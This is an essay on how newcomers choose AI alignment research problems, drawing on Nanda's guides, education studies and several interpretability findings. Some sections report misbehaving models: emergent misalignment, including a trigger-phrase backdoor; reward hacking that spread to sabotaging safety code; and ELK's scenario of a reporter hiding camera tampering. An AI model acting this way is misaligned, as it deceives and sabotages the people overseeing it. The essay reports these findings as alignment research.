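By then Nanda no longer recommended his own former line of work, research on toy networks trained on tasks like modular addition. He thought the field had shown that such networks can sometimes be interpreted, and he doubted that more detailed findings would carry over to real models. He had also come to think that completely reverse engineering a model was "basically doomed". But he told beginners not to worry about fads in their first few projects, since the aim was only to learn.

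But an outdated problem is less useful, even as practice. Someone who spent 2023 reverse-engineering toy networks was practising for a goal that the list's compiler had given up by 2025. Their coding and their skill at designing fair tests would still be useful, but some of their more specialised knowledge would not.

### Which skills a ready-made problem exercises

Nanda groups research skills by how quickly a learner gets feedback on them. Feedback is fastest for writing, running and debugging experiments, where the learner usually finds out within minutes or hours whether something worked. Any listed problem that involves running a model gives plenty of practice at this.

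Judging evidence takes longer to learn. In *My Research Process*, another of his 2025 guides, Nanda warned that "insufficient skepticism doesn't feel like insufficient skepticism from the inside". People who believe a false result feel as if they are doing research, so they need a way to find out that they are wrong. Toy problems are quite good for this. When Nanda thought he had worked out how a network did modular addition, he deleted everything that shouldn't have mattered if he was right. The network still worked, and in some cases performed better. A beginner can run the same check on a network trained to sort, but someone with a theory about the goals of a future superintelligence has no comparable test.

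Choosing problems is the slowest skill to learn. Researchers call this skill "research taste", and Nanda thinks people mostly learn it from experience, which he compares to training a neural network on very little data. If a learner gets one clear result an hour from debugging but needs three months to find out whether a project idea was any good, a year of full-time work provides well over a thousand lessons in debugging and four in choosing projects.

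Nanda therefore tells beginners to put off learning taste and to "cheat" by extending a paper or taking a problem from a mentor. When a reader of the 2025 guide asked how a beginner could tell whether a question was breaking new ground, Nanda replied that this was a matter of taste and that people starting out should just not care. So he and the critics agree that someone working on a ready-made problem gets little practice at choosing one, but they disagree about whether that practice can wait.

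Nanda has some grounds for thinking that work on listed problems can build research taste. He defines taste broadly, to include deciding which odd result to follow up, which experiment would settle a question and when to give up. Someone working on a listed problem makes such decisions every day, and he thinks that getting better at one of them often helps with the others. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, he says the best way to learn strategic thinking is to try things, predict what will happen and see where the predictions were wrong. A mentor can speed this up, and Nanda suggests guessing the mentor's advice before asking for it, then working out why any wrong guess was wrong.

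But in alignment, some choices may never get useful feedback. Researchers might not learn whether a problem was a bottleneck until someone builds a far more capable AI. A beginner can't learn to recognise bottlenecks from small projects, however many they do, if none of the projects shows whether they guessed right.

Nanda partly concedes this. A recent graduate asked him how long to spend comparing research agendas before committing to one. He recommended trying the basics, perhaps in a weekend project, because newcomers often get so absorbed in looking for the best thing to do that they never do anything. But he added that trying things helps less if someone's priority is to think deeply about "theories of change", meaning how a piece of research would lead to a good outcome. Critics of problem lists want newcomers to do this kind of thinking.

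### Whether practice on tidy problems carries over

Education researchers have studied a similar question in schools and universities. They distinguish well-structured problems, which have a right answer that a suitable procedure will produce, from ill-structured ones, which have no single certain answer. SERC's *Well structured versus Ill structured problems* (2010), a resource for teachers, gives converting units and solving an equation for *x* as examples of well-structured problems. Nanda's sorting problem is somewhere in between, because the question is clear and a learner can test an explanation, but no procedure is guaranteed to find one. Studies that compare the two extremes may therefore make listed problems look further from real research than they are.

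Shin, Jonassen and McGee (2003) gave students well-structured and ill-structured science problems and looked at what predicted their scores. Knowledge of the subject and skill at justifying an answer predicted scores on both. Students' attitudes to science and their "regulation of cognition", which means planning and monitoring their own thinking, predicted scores only on the ill-structured problems. *The Relationship Between Well-Structured And Ill-Structured Problem Solving In Multimedia Simulation* (Hong, 1998) had reported much the same pattern, but it was Shin's own doctoral dissertation, so it isn't independent confirmation.

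If research is similar, tidy problems exercise some of the abilities researchers need. A beginner who solves them learns the subject and gets used to defending an answer, but has less need to plan, because the problem comes with most of the plan. This gives both sides some support, but the evidence is indirect. Shin and colleagues measured which abilities correlated with high scores, and didn't train anyone on one kind of problem to test whether they improved at the other.

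A comparison of two kinds of practice would be more useful, and one exists, though it is far from alignment research. *Using a Structuredness Instrument to Characterize End of Course Projects*, a paper on engineering education, reports that Houdeshell (2004) found students learned significantly more from practising on ill-structured problems than on well-structured ones. According to the same paper, complex cases can be frustrating, and students' success with them depends partly on how familiar they are with the setting. Newcomers to alignment usually aren't familiar with the field's setting at all.

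### Failing first and being taught afterwards

Nanda's claim that a failed project can be a gain has better evidence behind it. In what education researchers call "productive failure", students attempt a problem before being taught how to solve it, usually fail, and then have a lesson on it. *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), a news release from ETH Zurich, publicised a meta-analysis of such methods by Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur. They combined 166 comparisons, from 53 studies, of students who tried problems first with students who had the lesson first.

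Students who tried the problems first did better on tests of understanding and of applying ideas to new situations, by an average of 0.36 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). If scores are normally distributed, the average student who tried first would score higher than about 64% of those who had the lesson first. The 51 comparisons that measured how well students carried out procedures showed essentially no difference (−0.03). Sinha and Kapur also gave an estimate of 0.87 after adjusting for publication bias, but their adjustment method uses only statistically significant results and tends to overestimate when the true effect varies between studies, so 0.36 is the safer figure.

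The release also describes a university course in which about 60% of students chose to attempt extra problems before five key lectures each semester. Previously, an average of 55% of students had passed the course, and the volunteers' success rate was 20% higher. This is weak evidence, because students who volunteer for extra work would probably have done better anyway.

The meta-analysis supports Nanda's advice to start research before reading everything. However, the students in those studies failed for an hour or a few days and then had a teacher explain the right answer. The advantage was larger when the teacher built the lesson on the students' own attempts. Someone who fails alone at a listed problem gets no such explanation. A mentor or a published solution could provide one, but many open problems have no published solution. Nanda's hour of reviewing each project is a partial substitute,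 although a beginner may not be able to see what went wrong.

Other studies have found that teaching first works better. Chen and Kalyuga (2019) reviewed research on both sides and noted that studies based on cognitive load theory, which focuses on the limits of working memory, consistently find this. They suggested that the best order may depend on how complex the material is, what type of knowledge it involves and how much the learner already knows. Newcomers to interpretability face complex material with little background, which is a good reason for Nanda's month of basics.

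As an exception in the meta-analysis, students learned general skills, such as designing an experiment that changes one thing at a time, slightly better with the lesson first. One proposed explanation is that the problem itself gives students little feedback on whether they are pursuing the right goal. Beginners who choose their own alignment problem are in much the same position. Starting on an open question and learning from failure may therefore work less well for choosing problems than for understanding how a network computes something, and the critics' alternative to lists has the same weakness as lists in teaching research taste.

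### When somebody else sets the goal

A few experiments bear on whether a concrete question directs learning. In 1983 John Sweller and colleagues taught students some geometry, then gave them diagrams and asked some to find one particular angle and others to find as many angles as they could. The students without a specific goal did better on similar problems afterwards. One explanation is that people with a specific goal focus on reaching it and have less attention left for how the problem works. Similarly, Nanda's beginner could use a borrowed technique to extract the network's procedure from its weights without learning why the technique works.

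In a closer comparison from 2015, Kapur had some students solve a problem he gave them before a mathematics lesson, while others made up and solved their own problems from the same material. The students who were given a problem understood the concept better, but those who made up their own were better at applying it to new situations. Critics of lists could fairly cite this as evidence that finding a question teaches something that answering one doesn't. But it also suggests that ready-made problems are better for learning the basic ideas, so a sensible course would include both kinds of exercise.

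All these studies tested something very different from research. About three-quarters of the comparisons in the meta-analysis were in mathematics or physics, many of the students were between 11 and 16, and their teachers knew the answers. Even the students who made up their own problems used data someone had given them. None of the studies followed anyone for years to see which problems they chose later, which is what the training argument is about.

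### What AI agents change

Nanda wrote his list when beginners had to do most of the work on a problem by hand. The experiment by Chen and colleagues showed that AI agents now finish many well-scoped research tasks. In September 2025, Nanda reported that basic interpretability agents could already solve auditing games, in which researchers give a model a hidden goal and someone else has to find it.

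A beginner's answer to such a problem is therefore worth less than it used to be, since anyone who wanted it could ask an agent. A finished project is also weaker evidence of skill. In his guide, Nanda calls public work a newcomer's best credential because it proves they can do research. But he also noticed that the people he mentored at MATS had become strikingly better within about six months, and he attributed much of the improvement to better language models. A funder who sees only the finished paper will struggle to tell how much the applicant can do.

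The exercise's value as practice depends on who does the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library they had never used. Half, chosen at random, could ask a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

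The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average on the 27-point quiz (0.74 standard deviations) and was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which fits the research on productive failure.

Scores also varied a great deal with how people used the assistant:

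| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
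| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the keener learners may have asked more questions. The overall difference is more reliable because assignment was random, but it comes from one library and a quiz taken straight afterwards. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with agents, because a person who delegates a whole task doesn't even have to think about what to ask.

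The sorting problem can therefore be good practice for one beginner and nearly useless for another who hands it to an agent. In his 2025 guide, Nanda told people working through coding tutorials to use AI only as a tutor and never to paste in its code, but he wanted them to rely on it heavily once they were doing research. Not everyone will manage to follow this advice. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, although paid participants have less reason to learn than someone who wants a research career.

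Agents also change which skills are worth practising. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, argues in its summary of the trial that people will still need to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes settings. For an alignment researcher, that makes judging evidence more important relative to writing code. A listed problem could still help a beginner who used it differently, for instance by trying to disprove an agent's explanation of the sorting network.

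Agents might even give beginners more practice at choosing problems. If an agent can finish a project in two days that used to take three months, a newcomer can try dozens of ideas in a year instead of four and see which ones are fruitful. That would help them learn faster how to find questions with interesting answers, which is one part of taste. It would help much less with learning to recognise a bottleneck, because the agent's results wouldn't show whether solving the problem had brought alignment any closer.

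## The second reply: concrete work exposes difficulties nobody had foreseen

Defenders of the second reply to the streetlight objection think people learn what is hard about alignment mostly by working on particular cases, and that some of these difficulties would never have appeared on anyone's list of bottleneck problems. They therefore dispute the steering argument's assumption that someone can say in advance which problems matter most. If they are right, critics who want newcomers to go straight to the hard problems may be sending them to the wrong ones.

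### Christiano on concrete difficulties

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who posed ELK, made a version of this reply in a 2022 comment under Soares's survey of alignment plans. Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theoretical group. He thought researchers should try to solve the hardest difficulties they could describe concretely, even if no single difficulty was the whole problem and they vaguely sensed that worse ones lay ahead. In his view, they should expect to learn general lessons on the way.

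He used "concrete" to mean that a person can give examples of the difficulty, explain why it defeats particular approaches and say where in a plan it would come up. The difficulty didn't have to be formal, let alone easy. ARC's staff would describe a way for an AI's abilities to carry over to situations far from its training, such as having an accurate causal model of the world or continuing to learn by trial and error after its release. They would then ask whether a proposed alignment method would carry over too. If it didn't, they added the gap to their list of problems.

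Christiano had examined Soares's sharp left turn in much the same way and found nothing that looked fatal. Soares worried that an AI might gain new abilities by some route other than training, such as redesigning its own way of thinking. Christiano replied that if alignment had worked up to that point, the AI would also see this as a danger and try to deal with it. He thought the vagueness of Soares's argument hid serious holes in it.

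Wentworth objected that Christiano was assuming away what may be the hardest step, finding a concrete statement that is faithful to the real problem. He preferred to watch for bottlenecks that recur when different plans fail, and then look for a general description of them. He compared ignoring such a pattern until somebody has stated it precisely to having no opinion on an updated covid vaccine until the final trial is over.

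Christiano was willing to generalise from failures, but he said that nobody had derived the sharp left turn from any, because existing plans fail for more basic reasons. He imagined a cryptographer trying to stop attackers from secretly intercepting messages, and a sceptic who says this misses the point because the real difficulty is that security is hard. He conceded that his method would be in trouble if there were a good argument that plans will fail in some way nobody can describe concretely, but he hadn't seen one.

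Christiano's argument gives little support to beginners' lists, because Nanda looked for problems that a newcomer was most likely to solve, whereas ARC wanted to find the weakest step of a plan. ARC's staff also found difficulties mainly by argument, so this version of the reply gives experiments no special role.

### faul_sname and the unbuilt streetlight

A forum user called faul_sname made a more experimental version of the reply in 2024, in the discussion where Benson-Tilsen called mainstream alignment research inevitably streetlighting. faul_sname wrote that no topic is lit "until someone builds the streetlight", and that a person who makes a specific effort can sometimes build one. faul_sname expected the most useful research to start with somebody trying something extremely simple, getting an odd result and investigating it, and expected that nobody would pick out such a project beforehand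 as the most promising. faul_sname compared talk of "the hard part" of alignment to planning for the hardest stretch of a mountain before reaching base camp, since what looks hard from far away may not be what stops the climbers.

During the exchange, faul_sname looked for an experiment that could address Benson-Tilsen's concern. Benson-Tilsen is interested in changes that reorganise a mind's whole way of thinking, which he compares to rewriting a program in a different style instead of adding a function to it. faul_sname suggested training a model on simple tasks in two styles of code, then on a harder task in only one of them, to see whether it could do the harder task in the other. Benson-Tilsen said this missed his point and described a study that would come closer. Researchers would take a mind that gambles and predicts simple physical systems without explicitly understanding probability,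 and try to tell from parts of its internals that it was developing probabilistic reasoning. faul_sname was keen to see something like this, though it was probably too big for a pilot project. Benson-Tilsen didn't particularly recommend it and still preferred theory. Even so, within a few messages they had turned a very abstract worry into a rough experiment, and they had needed Benson-Tilsen, the theorist, to explain what would count as a relevant test.

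Benson-Tilsen agreed that surprises from simple experiments are valuable, but only if the experimenters are studying the right thing. He doesn't think present language models are minds in the sense that matters, so he thinks surprises about them mostly teach people about language models. He also thought it was probably somewhat true that simple work builds tools and knowledge for harder work later. But he insisted on distinguishing research that addresses the hard parts now from research that arguably might do so in future, and said that putting off the hard parts is what streetlighting looks like.

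faul_sname thought much of this came down to how far language models do the same sort of thing as the more powerful AI of the future. The two also disagreed about where a theorist's feedback comes from. Benson-Tilsen relies on careful thought about human minds, including his own, while faul_sname doubted that people's memories of their own thinking are accurate.

### Gao and the early language models

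Leo Gao gave a third version of this reply in his argument with Wentworth. Gao recalled that some language researchers used to dismiss neural networks as shallow pattern matchers that picked up grammar without meaning. He thought this view was reasonable at the time, because the networks did fail at basic reasoning. But the researchers were wrong to conclude that bigger networks were no progress at all towards real intelligence. When GPT-2 wrote a passable news story about unicorns, Gao said, it was unclear whether this was a first step towards AGI or a passing amusement. He thought interpretability was in the same position and might equally turn out to be the thing that works or a dead end.

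Wentworth thought people could often judge such work early by asking whether it would still be relevant once researchers had solved the rest of the problem and much else had changed. He agreed with Gao about interpretability. Gao named four other promising lines of work, including the study of why neural networks generalise as they do, but Wentworth called them all basically useless in practice, except for one mathematical approach to generalisation.

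Gao's comparison relies on hindsight, because language models are an unfashionable idea already known to have worked. He also estimated that at least 90% of the papers at a major AI conference contribute nothing to AGI. If people can't judge research in advance, that is also a reason to fund the conceptual work that Benson-Tilsen prefers. The reply would be better supported by cases from alignment research in which a concrete project revealed a difficulty that theorists had missed.

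### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

One possible example of an unforeseen difficulty is from 2022. Researchers often study a network by ablation, which means deleting a part and seeing what changes. If the network still works, they have some reason to think the part wasn't important.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used ablation to find out how GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of GPT-2, fills in a missing name. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should output "Mary". They picked this task partly because a person can write down a simple procedure for it (find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other), so it was the kind of easily studied problem that the streetlight objection describes.

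GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, small parts that move information between words. Wang and colleagues found three that copied the right name to the output. They suspected that the model had spare copies, and they deleted all three heads at once to check that they hadn't missed any. To their surprise, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because eight other heads made up for the loss. Four of these had already behaved much like the main heads, but one had been copying the wrong name.

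Ablation can mislead researchers who use it as a safety test. Suppose they find the part of a model that produces some dangerous behaviour, delete it and see the behaviour continue. They might conclude that they had the wrong part, even though they had the right one and other parts compensated for its loss.

The finding also led to conceptual work. An obvious test of an explanation is faithfulness. The researchers run only the parts they have identified, called the circuit, and check that it does the task about as well as the whole model. Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87% of what the model did. But if a model has two copies of a mechanism and either is enough, someone who finds only one of them still passes this test. They therefore added a second test, completeness. If *F* is the score, *M* the model and *C* the circuit, then for every set *K* of parts in the circuit, the gap

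|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should be small. In the example with two copies, deleting the known copy leaves the circuit with nothing while the model carries on as before, so the gap is large. Their own circuit failed the harshest version of this test. When they searched for the worst possible *K*, they found a gap as large as 87% of the model's original score. A project on filling in names had shown that they needed a better definition of what it means to explain a model.

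Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused the compensation. Dropout is a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to manage without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported similar compensation in a much larger model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They noticed the compensation while trying to automate ablations. In the model's middle layers, it made up for about 70% of the loss from ablation.

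Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text. They found it for many heads, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the effect had a mundane cause, which is that models rescale their total signal before producing an output. Deleting a head usually makes the total smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda doubted that the rest had a single explanation.

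Researchers still disagree about what the backup heads are. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat them as dormant parts that start to matter when the main heads fail. They proved that measuring parts one at a time in an intact model may not distinguish a dormant backup from a useless part. Their method deletes the main heads, then measures how much more each remaining head matters. It ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

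Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think that nothing switches on at all. They varied the main part's signal gradually, from its normal value (λ = 1) through zero to the opposite (λ = −1), and measured how much another part *r* contributed to the right answer. The results fitted a straight line:

*E*ᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

If ownᵣ is 1 and γᵣ is −2, the part normally contributes −1, which counts slightly against the right answer. When the main signal is removed, the part contributes +1. Someone who only compares the model before and after a deletion would think a backup had switched on, but the part was already active as a counterweight. Seven of the ten GPT-2 heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in this way fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights. Gong and colleagues' account might still explain the other three.

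The work on backup heads didn't start with a published list. Wang and colleagues' paper came out a month before Nanda began his list, which he used to tell newcomers about the surprising finding and suggest what to do next. In *200 COP in MI: Techniques, Tooling and Automation*, the instalment of his series on methods, Nanda asked what was going on with backup heads. The online index to the series includes two related problems. One, under *Understanding Neurons*, is to find cases where ablations break, starting with these heads. The other, under *Circuits in the Wild* and rated C, is to find out what the heads do outside the original task. Rushing and Nanda's study of ordinary text was a step towards an answer. Three of the people who had worked on the problem (Arthur Conmy, Thomas McGrath and Nanda) later helped to write the 2025 list by Sharkey and colleagues.

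Benson-Tilsen could object that all this concerns the quirks of one kind of network. That is largely true of the dispute over counterweights, but the lesson about testing is more general, because any system with spare capacity could mislead researchers in the same way. The lesson is also close to one of his own worries, that a mind might contain a second version of a concept, far from the one researchers have found, which does some of the same work. In 2024 he complained that, as far as he knew, experimenters weren't trying to deal with this. But researchers who were only trying to explain how a model fills in a name came across backup heads, which are at most a crude mechanical version of such a duplicate.

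### What sparse autoencoders missed

Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into separate features, became very popular starting in late 2023. faul_sname used them as an example of a stepping stone. They only describe what is happening inside a model, but they led to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified a single feature.

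In March 2025 Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported on whether the features helped with a practical task, detecting users' harmful requests. The team had chosen a task where it thought the features should help. The usual tool is a probe trained on the model's raw activations, but such a probe may learn accidental patterns in its training examples and then fail on new ones. The team hoped that a probe restricted to a few meaningful features would be less prone to this.

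The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of request. A probe with one feature was much worse. One with about 20 features did well on familiar requests but was clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones, where the team had hoped it would do better. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team stopped giving priority to improving sparse autoencoders, though it still thought they were useful for exploring a model when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for.

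This was less of a surprise than the backup heads, because critics had doubted the method for some time. In the 2024 discussion, one participant told Benson-Tilsen that his worry about duplicate concepts was already a fairly standard criticism of it. The experiment added a comparison with a simple alternative on a task where success could be measured, and the result changed the minds of people who had worked extensively on the method.

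The test came from the team's own agenda rather than a problem list, though lists did contribute to the enthusiasm. Nanda's list was too early to include sparse autoencoders, but Apollo Research's 2024 list of ideas had a whole category on the theory and improvement of such methods. Newcomers who took projects from it were working on something that one of the leading teams would give up within a year. They may have learned a lot, but the category was a poor guide to what mattered, and critics of lists can reasonably count this in their favour.

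The case is a weak answer to Benson-Tilsen, because the team discovered a limit of one tool and nobody learned much about what makes alignment hard. It does show that people can publicly drop a comfortable line of work when the evidence goes against it, which the flinching model gives reason to doubt. But the team then announced, in December 2025, that it was turning away from the goal of fully reverse-engineering models and towards work it could check against measurable tasks, which Benson-Tilsen would presumably describe as moving closer to the streetlight.

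### Emergent misalignment

The result that most surprised alignment researchers came in February 2025. Jan Betley and colleagues had been studying whether models can describe habits they picked up in training. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and receives code with a security hole, without any warning about it. They then asked the model about topics unrelated to code.

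The model gave misaligned answers to eight such questions about 20% of the time. These included a claim that AI should enslave people and harmful advice to someone who was just bored. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

In the control experiments, a model trained on secure code behaved normally. So did one trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a security class, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code also mattered. In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. Its misaligned answers also appeared only with that phrase, so someone who tested the model without knowing the phrase would have missed them.

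The evidence that people hadn't foreseen this is unusually good. Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real ones highly surprising. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and has thought about the hard problems for longer than almost anyone, said he wouldn't have predicted it either.

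No published list had included the question of whether training on insecure code would change a model's opinions about humanity. At most, the result falls under the study of how networks generalise, one of the broad directions Gao had recommended to Wentworth shortly before. That is some evidence for Gao's position, since Wentworth had called this direction, among others, basically useless. The result also fits faul_sname's description of how discoveries start. But it gives little support to lists of well-scoped problems, because a beginner working through one would have had no reason to run the experiment.

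Of the three surprises, this one goes furthest towards answering Benson-Tilsen, because it gave theorists something new to argue about on a question they already cared about. Soares's argument centres on what happens to an AI's values when it moves beyond its training, and in this experiment researchers saw a narrow lesson spread into a model's general behaviour. Yudkowsky thought this was possibly very good news, because it suggested that good traits, including writing secure code, had become tangled up together inside the model. If that were also true of more powerful systems, training an AI to be good in some respects might help make it good in others.

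In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that when a model learned to cheat on coding tasks of the kind the company uses in training, it began to misbehave in other ways and sometimes tried to sabotage code for safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the other misbehavior. The 2016 list had included this kind of cheating, called reward hacking, as a way for a system to fail at its task. It took experiments to discover that reward hacking can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere, which makes the problem more important.

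Still, these were all present-day language models. Nobody has shown that the spread would work the same way in an AI that had started to invent its own concepts, and Benson-Tilsen doesn't expect language models to be a good guide to such an AI. Someone who shares that view can accept every result here and still say that, at most, these results might bear on the hard parts later.

### Sensor tampering, found by argument

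Sensor tampering, the difficulty at the centre of ELK, was by contrast identified through a thought experiment. When Christiano, Cotra and Xu described it in 2021, no AI could have guarded a room, understood that a thief was fooling the camera with a photograph, and kept quiet about it, so they couldn't have come across the problem in a real experiment.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes one strategy after another and argues that each could fail. Suppose an AI guards a room that people watch through a camera. Researchers train a "reporter" to answer questions about the room, using examples where people can check the truth. The reporter might learn to say what the AI knows, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the camera would believe. Both kinds of reporter would give the same answers on every correctly labelled example, so training would not favour the honest one. Their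 answers would differ only when someone had fooled the camera, which is when an honest answer matters most.

Christiano and his co-authors considered richer training data and ways of penalising the dishonest reporter, and found arguments against these too. This search led them to another difficulty, which they call ontology identification. An AI may understand the world through concepts that don't match human ones, so it can be unclear what a truthful answer in human terms would be.

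This counts against the idea that people find difficulties mainly by experiment. People found a serious problem by thinking, years before anyone could have observed it. If the critics are right that powerful AI may give people only one chance, that advance warning is more useful than a surprise from an experiment. But it supports Christiano's version of the reply, because he and his colleagues made progress by insisting on a specific room, a specific camera and a specific way for each plan to fail. Even Benson-Tilsen, who is scathing about most experimental work in this area, acknowledged that ELK's problem statement addresses his worry about duplicate concepts, though he didn't think any proposed solution does.

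In 2023 a group at Redwood Research tried to make part of this problem easier to study. It published a set of tasks in which a language model can predict several measurements of an outcome, and someone may have tampered with all of them. Researchers know the true outcome, so they can check whether a method catches the tampering, and a newcomer could start work in a week. But the tasks leave out the situation that worried Christiano most, in which the AI's concepts are so unlike human ones that nobody could write down the right answer.

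## The third reply: an easy place to search can be the right one

Some alignment researchers accept that they work on the easier problems and think they are right to. One LessWrong user, reviewing *The Field of AI Alignment*, wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting "is actually correct prioritization by tractability". The reviewer granted that streetlighting is sometimes a problem but thought Wentworth's remedies were misguided. The reviewer was probably Thomas Kwa, who has worked at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The review mentions a comment its author had written the year before, and one of Kwa's comments fits.

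Tractability is how much progress a given amount of effort is likely to produce. Nanda defended toy problems as practice, regardless of how useful their answers were. Someone who argues from tractability makes the stronger claim that an easy problem can be the best use of even an experienced researcher's time.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

People who compare problems in this way usually weigh tractability against importance and neglectedness (how little effort a problem already receives). In an appendix to their 2021 list, Hendrycks and colleagues gave each of the twelve problems one to three points on each factor. Three points for importance means progress would directly reduce the more plausible risks of permanent catastrophe. Three for neglectedness means leading conferences consistently publish few papers on the problem. Three for tractability means a large effort would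 be very fruitful, while one means it currently wouldn't be, possibly because researchers are stuck on a conceptual question.

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection (noticing the unfamiliar) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Hidden functions, such as backdoors | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Proxy gaming (exploiting flaws in a measure of success) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Machine learning for cybersecurity | 2 | 3 | 3 |
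| Resisting attackers | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Clarifying human values | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unintended consequences | 2 | 3 | 1 |

On these ratings, researchers who prefer tractable problems give up very little importance. Five of the twelve problems got full marks for importance, and all five got at least two points for tractability. The two least tractable problems got only middling marks for importance. One of them, unintended consequences, includes the robot that knocks over vases.

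Critics of lists would reply that the table covers only problems on the list, so it can't include a bottleneck that nobody has managed to state. Hendrycks and colleagues called the ratings a rough sketch and noted that a popular problem can have neglected parts. For example, many people worked on resisting attackers, but few worked on unforeseen attacks.

They also warned that researchers on very popular problems may get in each other's way or find that someone else publishes first. But they thought newcomers might be more useful on a popular problem that is ready to start on than on one where the field is stuck conceptually. This is nearly the opposite of Benson-Tilsen's advice. They offered no evidence for their view, and they added that if everyone in the field followed the same ratings, the neglected problems would suddenly become crowded.

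In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a later guide for researchers, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) tied tractability more closely to measurement. They wrote that a problem is more likely to be tractable if it has measurable benchmarks and researchers are making progress on them. A critic could say this describes a streetlight, since rising scores show that researchers can raise them, but not that doing so makes a catastrophe less likely. A model may also do better on a safety benchmark only because it has become more capable in general. For instance, image classifiers that are more accurate on ordinary pictures also tend to be better at spotting anomalies. Hendrycks and Mazeika knew this, so they asked researchers to measure general ability alongside safety and to show that their method improves the balance between the two.

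The argument also depends on how much problems differ in tractability. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines tractability as the share of a problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. It assumes that each further doubling solves a similar share, and takes 10% as typical. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to be 10% solved. The post claims that most problems solvable in theory are at least that tractable. A problem ten times more tractable than the typical one would be completely solved after a single doubling, so most solvable problems would fall within a range of about 100 times.

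If that is right, greater tractability can make up for a large but not unlimited difference in importance. Someone who thinks a bottleneck is 1,000 times as important as a listed problem should still prefer the bottleneck if the two are equally neglected. The preference would usually be stronger because the bottleneck would usually have fewer researchers, and ten more people double the effort on a problem with ten researchers but add only 1% to the effort on a problem with 1,000.

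The assumption of steady returns is doubtful for conceptual work, though, since several doublings might achieve nothing until somebody finds the right question.

### A rule for where to look next

Search theory, a branch of mathematics that grew out of the hunt for submarines in the Second World War, has an exact rule for the man who lost his keys. For each place where they might be, let *p* be the probability that they are there, *d* the probability that one look finds them if they are, and *c* the cost of a look. He should look next where

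*p* × *d* / *c*

is largest. After each failure he should lower *p* for the place he has just searched and compare the values again.

Since *p* × *d* is the chance that the next look succeeds, the rule picks the look with the highest chance of success per unit of effort. This order takes the least effort on average, as a comparison of two looks, X and Y, shows. If X comes first and succeeds, he saves the effort of Y, so the average saving is X's chance of success times the effort Y takes. If Y comes first, the average saving is Y's chance times the effort X takes. The first saving is larger, and X should come first, whenever X has the higher chance of success per unit of effort.

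Suppose every look takes the same effort, so *c* makes no difference. The man thinks there is a 20% chance that his keys are under the lamp, where a look would find them half the time, and an 80% chance that they are in the dark park, where a look would find them only 5% of the time. His chance of finding them with one look is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 under the lamp and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 in the park. He should start under the lamp, even though he thinks the keys are probably in the park.

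He should move to the park after two failed looks under the lamp, because each failure halves the lamp's value, first to 0.05 and then to 0.025, which is below the park's. (Each failure also makes the places he hasn't just searched slightly more likely, but accounting for this raises both values by the same factor, so it doesn't change which is larger.) He should then search the park ten times before trying the lamp again.

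If he thought there was only a 2% chance that the keys were under the lamp, the values would be 0.01 for the lamp and 0.049 for the park, and he should look in the park 31 times before trying the lamp. With these chances of spotting the keys, he should start under the lamp if he thinks there is more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) that they are there.

The answer also depends on who is looking. A beginner might have only a 1% chance per look of finding the keys in the park, which gives a look there a value of 0.008, and should look under the lamp four times first. Someone with a 20% chance per look should go straight to the park, because a look there has a value of 0.16. So Hendrycks and colleagues could be right to send newcomers to problems that are ready to start on, and Wentworth could also be right to want people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, who he thinks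 can see how to approach the hard problems.

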